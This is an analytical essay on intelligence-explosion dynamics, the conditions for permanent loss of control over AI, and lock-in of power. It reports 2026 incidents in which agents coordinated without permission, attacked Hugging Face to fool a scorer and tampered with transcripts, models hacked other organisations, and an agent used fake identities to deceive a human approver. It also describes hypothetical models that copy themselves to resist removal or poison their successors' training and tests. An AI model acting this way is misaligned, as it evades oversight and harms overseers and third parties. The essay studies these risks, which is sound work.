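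Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous doubling. The workforce doing that research is twice as large, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1). In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use for gains in training efficiency from software alone.

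| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.79 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fourth doubling | 11 months | 4.5 months | 2.25 months |
| Time to become 16 times as efficient | 30 months | 18 months | 13 months |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 the growth rate rises even without extra people or chips. In that respect, 1 is like a tipping point. But the loop has no second resting state like the one in the cubic equation, and it has no hysteresis, so if r fell back below 1, the acceleration would end at the same value at which it began.

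In full, Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β. Both parameters come from their model of the growth of software quality A, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 1, the full definition is the same as the simple version. Otherwise, r still determines whether progress accelerates, but r alone doesn't determine how fast.

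In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the parameters behind these estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This is the basis for Chan and colleagues' claim that progress would speed up tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation, provided that r stays at these levels and nothing else slows progress.

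The λ value of 1.40 looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Growth models of this kind normally keep λ at or below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, a problem Chan and colleagues mention. If λ is 1 and r keeps its average value of about 1.39, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, but the date depends on λ as well as r.

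### What could slow the loop

In fields such as farming, drug development and computer hardware, a constant rate of progress has required more and more researchers. Estimates of r already include these diminishing returns, so a value above 1 means that the AI workforce grows fast enough to overcome them. But the 90% intervals for the three subfields are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1, at which the loop fades. Ho and Whitfill warn that the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. They estimated research labour by counting the researchers who had published in each subfield, while the computing power available to those researchers was growing rapidly. Some of the progress credited to ideas may have come from this extra computing power, in which case the true r is lower. But most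 estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true r could be higher.

Replying to the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack adequate support, partly because good ideas become harder to find. There are now numerical estimates of r, but their intervals are so wide that they only partly address his objection. It is still a good objection to treating accelerating growth as the default.

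Computing power is also a constraint, because researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and only about 10% to final training runs. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. More efficient software wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because the models being tested would grow too. But researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, and nobody knows how much they could learn this way.

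*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers a standard economic formula for combining labour L with computing power K. If the two have equal weight, the pace of progress is (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where a negative ρ means that each input needs the other. With ρ at −0.2 and K fixed, unlimited labour multiplies the pace by at most 2⁵, or 32, which is close to Forethought's thirtyfold limit. A lack of computing power would eventually end the acceleration, but perhaps too late to matter. By the same formula, a tenfold pace needs about 800 times today's research labour, roughly the increase from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones. A more negative ρ would lower the limit sharply, and nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

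Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced this text by having models generate attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This should work for much of AI research too, since an AI agent can change a program and measure the result, though in biology feedback is slower and more expensive.

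*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Recursive self-improvement needs only the narrow ones, so AI might become extraordinarily good at optimising software while improving much more slowly at medicine or management. This narrow progress would probably help early with cyberattacks, because they are digital and easy to test, and later with the design of weapons that need laboratory work.

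Tasks that AI can't do could limit the gains from automating the rest. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computing cost. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient and doesn't improve the other, the total cost falls to 50.5% of its original level, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts that stall until AI can also improve the slower process. In one theoretical study of both software and hardware, sufficiently fast automation could still trigger an explosion. Researchers have almost no data on which tasks will resist automation. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

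The last friction is the time it takes to train a model. A leading company's training run can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers the company has. Companies can save time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also points out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. They might continue to do so, but probably not without limit.

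Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much depends on that limit. With r at 1.5, the simple formula gives infinitely many doublings within 22 months. No one in the field seems to expect that literally, but some definitions of an intelligence explosion require it. Ord instead models progress as separate rounds of improvement and calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so capability cannot become infinite however much each round adds. It can still grow faster than exponentially for a while. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while machines replaced people in the process, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off.

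*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with different mathematics. It divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. This ratio works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, and above 1 each gain produces a larger gain in the next cycle. If the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, the extra progress from any improvement takes at least about five months to double, no matter how much research the company does within each cycle. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

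Physical experiments impose a stricter limit than training runs. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated an agent that chose experiments perfectly. It needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each took one. Most of that gap follows directly from the test times Luuk set, but the simulation makes clear that a superhuman researcher would still have to wait for cells to grow. AI research mostly avoids this delay, as Luuk accepts that digital fields generally do.

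### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show that both companies are rapidly automating their own work. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

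Outsiders can't check these figures, and the companies gain commercially from looking advanced. The figures also measure activity more than progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't necessarily mean they produced eight times as many useful ideas. Estimates of productivity gains are lower and less consistent. In a survey by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a self-reported figure of roughly 4 times.

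Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much AI progress would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the score by about 4.5 points. In recent years, software efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled annually, which suggests that a given percentage increase in effort yields about the same percentage increase in efficiency. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points would therefore have to double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point. The researchers roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, so doubling efficiency now raises productivity by only about 50%.

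By this calculation, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, but the margin is uncertain. The tripling of software efficiency is one of several estimates. The highest that Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold gain each year, which would lower the requirement in their formula to about 7% per point, a level AI already exceeds. The huge increase in computing for AI coders raises the requirement, because if research effort is growing faster than they assumed, each unit of it achieves less.

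Other evidence also suggests that the threshold lies ahead. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress, even though AI writes most of its code. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't reached the required level, although they expect newer systems to be close to it. Their tenfold scenario is compatible with the finding that the loop is too weak today, because the scenario begins only after AI has automated all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

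In Burtsev's basic model, a company that hires more people or buys more chips speeds up its research without changing whether the feedback amplifies itself, so fast progress would not show that the feedback had passed the critical level. The feedback could also pass that level while progress still looked ordinary. Measuring the feedback within one company may not be enough either. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 for their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

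### Whether an explosion would be irreversible

An intelligence explosion would not be practically irreversible as long as some group could switch off the computers running it. Those computers would be in known buildings, and whoever controlled them could slow or stop the research. The explosion might also end without intervention, because the remaining ideas could become so hard to find that the feedback fell below the critical level again.

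A motivated government might not remain able to stop automated AI research. If several countries were running it, one government could shut down its own laboratories but not its rivals'. AI systems might also escape their operators' control, or the first group to automate research might become too powerful for anyone to restrain.

Slowing the research would also be easier than undoing its discoveries. If the company stopped, it would still have its most capable model and the methods that produced it, and could resume from there. It could in principle destroy them if it had kept them secret, but not if they had leaked.

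The greater danger is that an explosion would leave people less time to prevent other harms. In the scenario of Chan and colleagues, nine doublings of efficiency take 17 months instead of 40 at today's pace. Suppose the ninth doubling makes a new biological weapon feasible, and a defence takes two years to build. If work on the defence starts at the same time as the doublings, it is ready 16 months before the weapon becomes feasible at today's pace, but 7 months after in an explosion.

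*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a general speed-up would be harmful because people don't think, argue or learn faster when technology does. If everything accelerated equally, the same events would just happen sooner. If the past century's events had taken a decade, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Their forecast of a century of technological progress in under ten years assumes that AI accelerates science in general, so it would be wrong if the explosion were confined to a few fields.

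Larger jumps between models would also remove chances to learn. Ord observes that society might never see the ill effects of moderately powerful systems, because a single release would take developers past that stage. Small accidents with such systems could otherwise reveal faults while people could still correct them.

An intelligence explosion could also speed up AI safety research, and faster medical progress would save lives. Having less time to respond would matter least for digital defences, which AI can also accelerate, and most for measures that require building factories, passing laws or persuading rival governments.

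People might also notice the acceleration late. In the same scenario, the pace of progress takes about a year to triple, then less than five more months to exceed ten times its starting level. A government that waited for the tripling before starting a two-year programme of preparation would be less than five months into it when the pace passed the tenfold mark.

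## Permanent loss of control over AI systems

An intelligence explosion would be reversible until nobody could switch off the computers running it, at which point the loss of control would be permanent. Most disobedient AI systems would be easy to stop, although people often discuss this danger as if any such system were close to taking over.

### From misbehaviour to permanent loss

An AI system acts outside its instructions when it does something its operator didn't ask for and wouldn't have allowed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet. The laboratory notices and shuts the system down, so it never loses control of it.

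People lose control if the system carries on after they have tried to stop it. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might take months to remove. If they eventually removed every copy, the loss of control would have been temporary, however much damage it did. A permanent loss requires four further conditions:

- The system can run on computers that its operator doesn't control.
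- It has a continuing supply of computing power, electricity and money.
- It can resist removal, for example by hiding or making more copies.
- The people responding are too slow, or they depend on the system so heavily that they can't afford to switch it off.

To remove the copies, responders would have to clear computers faster than the copies spread. Suppose that each day the copies spread to one new computer for every four they occupy. Responders would then need to clear more than a fifth of the total each day, and keep going until none were left. If they cleared 99.9% of 10,000 computers and then stopped, the copies on the remaining ten would spread to 10,000 again in about a month.

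Carlsmith suggests that removing every copy of an AI system that has escaped human control might require shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. A government that could do this might still refuse, because hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on them and would stop working.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that represent the world well enough to work out how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The systems also outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise of his argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

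| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't, and look attractive enough to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
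| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also warned against taking the figure too seriously, because low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

His estimates imply that if power-seeking AI did a trillion dollars of damage, people would still avoid permanent disempowerment in three out of five cases. The first four premises multiply to 13.5%, the chance of that much damage. Including the fifth, that the AI permanently disempowers people, reduces this to 5.4%.

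A long chain of premises may bias the total estimate downward because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the framing also encourages low estimates, because the question is whether people will avoid a catastrophe rather than whether they will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and got 5% again, but he chose those numbers to agree with the originals, so they are not an independent check.

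### Whether people will build and use such systems

The main objection to the early premises is that people may not need AI that plans, because many specialised tools could together do the same work without any of them pursuing its own objective. Carlsmith would find that very reassuring, and this possibility accounts for most of the 20% chance he gives that incentives to build AI that plans will be weak.

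Developments since 2021 have weakened this objection. AI agents can plan, and companies now sell them and use them in their own research. Anyone who considers the first two premises settled would get about 10% from the remaining four. But today's agents still fall short of what the argument requires. According to The New Indian Express, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems have only the beginnings of some of the abilities they would need to escape human control.

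Developers might also use a system they knew was risky. Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than people, confine them to a laboratory and reward them with food for intellectual work. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, many people would want to use them. Others would want their help to win elections or wars, and anyone who refused would fall behind. Each use would give the chimpanzees a little more influence outside the laboratory.

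### Whether their goals would diverge from their makers'

A misaligned system, in Carlsmith's sense, competently pursues an objective its designers didn't intend. A trading program that loses money because it predicted a share price incorrectly has made an error, but that doesn't make it misaligned. Misalignment in this sense is more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation.

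Market pressure is a good reason to doubt that misaligned systems would spread. Customers don't want an assistant that ignores them, companies test their products, and training could penalise every attempt to seek power that the developers observe. A system also has to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one. Carlsmith gives the third premise a probability of only 40% because of such considerations.

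Tests measure behaviour, and several different objectives can produce the same behaviour. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. A system with long-term objectives would also have a reason to behave well until its release, provided it could recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, therefore lists among its preconditions that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith calls such deception a fairly specific behaviour that developers will be looking for. Finding it depends on being able to examine a system's objectives more directly than by watching what it does.

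### Whether they would seek power and get it

Misaligned systems can do harm without seeking power. Carlsmith describes one that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should. Such a system would be much more dangerous if it also resisted engineers trying to correct it.

He expects many misaligned systems to do something like this because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective. In an experiment at OpenAI, two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. They earned rewards only for hiding or finding, but learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps.

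In their 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution gave to humans and which machines need not share. This is a good reply to stories about machines that crave power, but a weaker one to Carlsmith, who describes systems that would seek control only as a means to something else. Sienicki and Sienicki take a position between these two, arguing that such behaviour depends on a system's objective and the constraints around it, so a capable AI won't necessarily seek power.

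Seeking power is also much easier than getting it. An AI system that outperforms any individual person may still lose to a large organisation, especially one with loyal AI systems of its own. It might have to compete with other misaligned systems, and it could not secretly build a chip factory, because one costs billions of dollars.

Carlsmith replies that no single AI system has to take over for humans to lose control. Humans collectively decide what happens to chimpanzees, even though no individual human rules the world. People would be in a similarly weak position if nearly all of the most capable AI systems were misaligned and produced most of the world's scientific and economic growth. The systems could become this dominant peacefully, by selling things people want to buy.

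### Whether the loss would be permanent

Permanence is the hardest part of the argument to support, because people respond to disasters. After a serious failure, companies could recall products, legislators could pass laws, and governments could agree to ban some kinds of AI. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, and societies have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. Weaker AI systems would probably fail first, which would give people practice at responding. Carlsmith finds it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly severe failures.

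Loss of control over AI could be harder to reverse than earlier disasters. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable AI system could hide from the people trying to stop it, anticipate their response, and wait until they were unable to carry it out. Defenders might also have weaker AI than the system they were fighting, because safety measures can be expensive and reduce performance, and careless developers skip them.

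AI systems' dependence on human workers seems the best reason to doubt that any of them could take permanent control within the next few years. This dependence was also an obstacle in RAND's extinction scenarios. Until robots can do the work, people who lost control of the software could still refuse to maintain the hardware. A system might pay, deceive or threaten enough workers to keep some sites running, but it would be far more secure if it could rely on robots instead.

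People might instead settle for sharing power with a system they could not remove. Carlsmith doubts that this would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power and plenty of opportunities to do so. This doubt is reasonable, but it depends on the system having long-term goals. A system whose only goal was to finish a task, or to keep running in some limited domain, might not try to change the arrangement.

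An AI takeover could also last a long time and then end. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires both that AI systems disempower nearly everyone and that they do so permanently, but he gives no separate probability for permanence. An AI regime might break down after fifty years because of a technical fault or a conflict among its systems. But people would benefit only if they were ready to take over, since they would be no better off if another AI system replaced the first. An argument for permanence therefore has to show that humans could not regain power, not that any particular system would survive.

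Some philosophers would still deny that the result must be a catastrophe, since very intelligent systems might discover what is morally right and act on it. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely. A program designed to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets more intelligent, even if it learns what people mean by a good move. He accepts that humanity might one day choose to share power with AI, but he is concerned about AI systems that take power without giving humanity that choice.

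### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that they began to communicate and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

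The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without permission, attack targets outside their task and try to alter the record of what they did. It is much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting power, because fooling a scorer is a short-term goal and nothing published suggests that the agents had a plan for after the test. About 500 of the agents didn't join the attack, but this is evidence that the tendency is less widespread only if they had the chance to join and declined.

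Anthropic disclosed days later that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August. The problem therefore isn't confined to one company, but the models didn't necessarily have harmful objectives. A model told to hack may attack a real organisation because it mistakes it for part of the exercise, which would be dangerous but not misalignment in Carlsmith's sense. The New Indian Express also notes that people had disabled some guardrails in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases.

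AISI documented an agent that created fake identities and tried to manipulate a software developer into approving malicious code. Many safety plans rely on a person to approve important actions, and this agent tried to get past that safeguard by deception. One documented attempt doesn't show how often agents would do this or how many alert reviewers they would fool.

As far as is publicly known, people regained control in every case. None of the incidents met the four conditions for a permanent loss. The agents at Hugging Face came closest to meeting the first by operating on computers without permission, but they had no known way to keep running after OpenAI shut them down. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain.

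### A swarm that takes over the internet

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic's chief executive to make the most specific prediction of a loss of control so far. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written in September, argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Amodei thinks that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

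Security specialists disagreed about the threat that swarms of AI agents pose to the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify is among those who think the internet is too fragmented for a complete takeover, and she would rather ask what "take over" means in practice.

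Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argues that cost would constrain AI agents more than an ordinary botnet, which runs almost free on the machines it hijacks. Agents need a model and a lot of computing power. A company that hosts the model can cut them off, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model has to pay for the computers. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". At the hourly price AISI recorded for GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardened test network, 1,200 agents would cost about $300,000 a day. That would deter most criminals, but a successful swarm would steal computing power instead of paying for it.

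Sabin also points out that OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers, the filters that block harmful activity, for the July test. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how released products behave, but a better one to what happens inside AI companies, which have to switch off such filters to find out what a new model can do. This means the most capable models will keep running without some of their protections before each release.

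Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses doomsday scenarios in general. He told Gulf News that the arguments "don't really hold water" and are science fiction, and that AI companies find them tempting because they help recruit a certain kind of employee. But a motive for exaggerating doesn't make a claim false, and the recruiting motive doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to give a similar warning.

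Greg Notch of the security company Expel makes a more useful criticism by asking for the steps between the idea of a malicious swarm and the predicted result. Amodei gave few, and Coxon has conceded that he finds it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. Without those steps, nobody can tell whether AI companies will develop the missing ability by September 2027.

A swarm of AI agents therefore seems unlikely to take over the entire internet within a year, but it could quite possibly do billions of dollars of damage through a few shared suppliers. Neither would be a permanent loss of control. Even hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be less than the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and people could rebuild infected systems one network at a time if they could keep the agents from returning.

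### Misaligned systems that shape their successors

A botnet would be visible, but an AI company could lose control of its systems while its products appeared to work perfectly. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

Suppose a company's current model writes most of the code for the next one, generates much of its training data and helps test it. If the current model has an objective that nobody has noticed, it could choose data that give the next model the same objective, or design tests that fail to reveal it. The next model would then do the same for its own successor. Meanwhile, the company's researchers would do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the expertise to spot a fault.

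Repeated checks protect a company only if they are independent. If each check has an 80% chance of finding the fault, three independent checks over three generations would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the faulty model runs all three checks, or has learned how to pass one of them, a fault that escapes the first check may escape the rest. In the worst case, the chance of missing it stays at 20% however many generations the company tests.

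A model with such an objective might behave well for years after release. Carlsmith observes that open power-seeking makes sense for a system only when the likely gain outweighs the risk of discovery and correction. The point of no return could come well before the system seeks power openly, possibly without any dramatic event, once people had neither an AI system they could trust nor enough expertise of their own to find and repair the fault.

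Nobody has shown that any existing model has passed an objective on to its successor, and doing so would be difficult. The model would have to influence its successor toward that objective without leaving evidence in the data or the code, and the successor would have to retain the objective through training that the developers had designed for other purposes. If a company had kept an older model that it trusted, along with the original data, it could also start again from there and lose a year or two of progress, but it would do so only if it had a reason to suspect a fault.

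Researchers might find one by examining a model's internal workings, but TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei admitting that they understand only "a tiny fraction" of what goes on inside these models. He also wants every leading company to let in permanent outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that they would assess the training process as well as the finished models. That would address this danger better than testing products before release, as long as the evaluators didn't rely on the same AI systems they were checking.

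### Whether an accident would be warning enough

Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for early cases in which weak systems seek power and people stop them. He would rather they came early, when systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to learn from the warnings. He thinks many people are too optimistic in expecting such warnings to produce an adequate response if AI progress is gradual.

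Developers may correct an AI system's bad behaviour without correcting its cause. Down To Earth describes much of AI evaluation as a cycle of testing a system, finding a failure and patching it. More capable systems may also be caught misbehaving less often because they are better at predicting what people will notice. And some developers may accept the risk even after everyone understands it. Similarly, emissions remain a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s.

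The reaction to the 2026 incidents supports both views. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit independent evaluators as Anthropic had. The companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, and such agreement among competitors would have seemed unlikely a few months earlier.

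Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay, though he acknowledged a need for some regulation. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had warned in July that AI must not evade human control, but he dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In December, Amodei was still setting out principles for legislation in a second essay. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practice at Anthropic was "woefully inadequate".

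The July attack may have been too mild to change many minds. Amodei thinks it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Governments would find it harder to ignore an accident that killed thousands of people, but a system able to cause one would also be harder to stop.

Fewer incidents in 2027 could mean either that developers had removed the tendency or that their models had become better at concealing it. To tell which, evaluators would need tests that the models didn't recognise as tests, or a way to read a model's objectives directly.

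## Lock-in of power and values

AI systems that always obeyed their operators would make a loss of control unlikely, but they might also let those operators hold power, or keep their chosen values in force, for much longer than any past regime has.

### Path dependence in markets

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces QWERTY's success to the spread of touch typing. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew. QWERTY's small early lead therefore grew until a rival layout would have had to win over typists and offices at once.

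The economist W. Brian Arthur studied the general case of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer values their favourite at 10 and the other at 8, and each existing user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once one technology leads by more than 20 users, even people who prefer the other choose it, and the lead can only grow. It takes about 440 buyers on average to reach that point, and the random order in which they arrive decides which technology wins.

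According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, buyers can still leave an old technology if the present value of the gain from the new one exceeds the cost of switching. Otherwise, staying is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone. This equilibrium can be inefficient, because everyone might be better off if they all switched together.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that there was little good evidence that QWERTY was worse than its rivals. *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a later experiment that supported them, in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 whether people in a market would stay with an inferior product and found no examples. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger existed mainly in theory and not in real markets. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, judged QWERTY and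 relatives such as AZERTY and QWERTZ to be highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. David held to his view, and in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* he suggested that economists resisted his ideas because of what they had already invested in older ones.

The sceptics' case has little bearing on lock-in by AI, though it is a good one about products that people can compare and replace. No one uses force to keep a keyboard layout in use. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 was expensive, but no one had the power to prevent it. A regime that used AI to protect itself could find and stop the people who wanted change, however large the benefits of changing had become.

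Such a regime is hard to fit into a definition based on what people can change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that rulers who shape society as they like could change it at any time but never do. He prefers the definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of the long-term future locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The test of practical irreversibility, whether any motivated group could reverse a change, has a similar difficulty, because a regime might ensure that no such group ever formed.

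### How an institution might last for a million years

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, though it need not be more intelligent than people. They argue that an institution with such AI could store its values exactly and have AI systems pursue them faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed the institution, it could also prevent disruption for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

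They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would do it. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose founders could never revise its goals. They consider their arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less certain of the one about faithful pursuit. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

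Storing values exactly is the easiest part of locking them in. Writing preserves a founder's words but not what the founder would have thought about a problem that arose centuries later, which is why people still argue over how the Bible applies to new technologies. An institution could instead store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. The founders' successors could then run the stored mind and ask it about new problems.

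Digital copies also allow errors to be corrected almost perfectly. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a piece of information, each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, and the institution restores all the copies each year to match the majority.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is corrupt in a given year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
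| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion |

With 15 copies, the chance of losing the item at any time in a million years is less than one in a million. The same method works for calculations, if several machines do each step and pass on the most common answer. But the method only works if errors are independent, and a single earthquake could destroy every copy in a building. The institution would therefore spread its copies around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

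To pursue the values faithfully, the institution would need aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its designers intended. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than today's companies do. It could use slow and expensive testing methods because it could forbid others from running faster, less safe systems. If even this version were never solved, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI systems would end up in charge.

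Natural disasters would be a smaller threat to an AI-run institution than to people, because AI systems don't need harvests and could run on nuclear power or stored energy while dust from an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption blocked the sun. Even for people, Toby Ord puts the chance that a natural disaster causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that constant rate, a human civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years.

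### The usual causes of decay

Past regimes have ended or changed for reasons that might not apply to an institution run by AI.

| Cause | Example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
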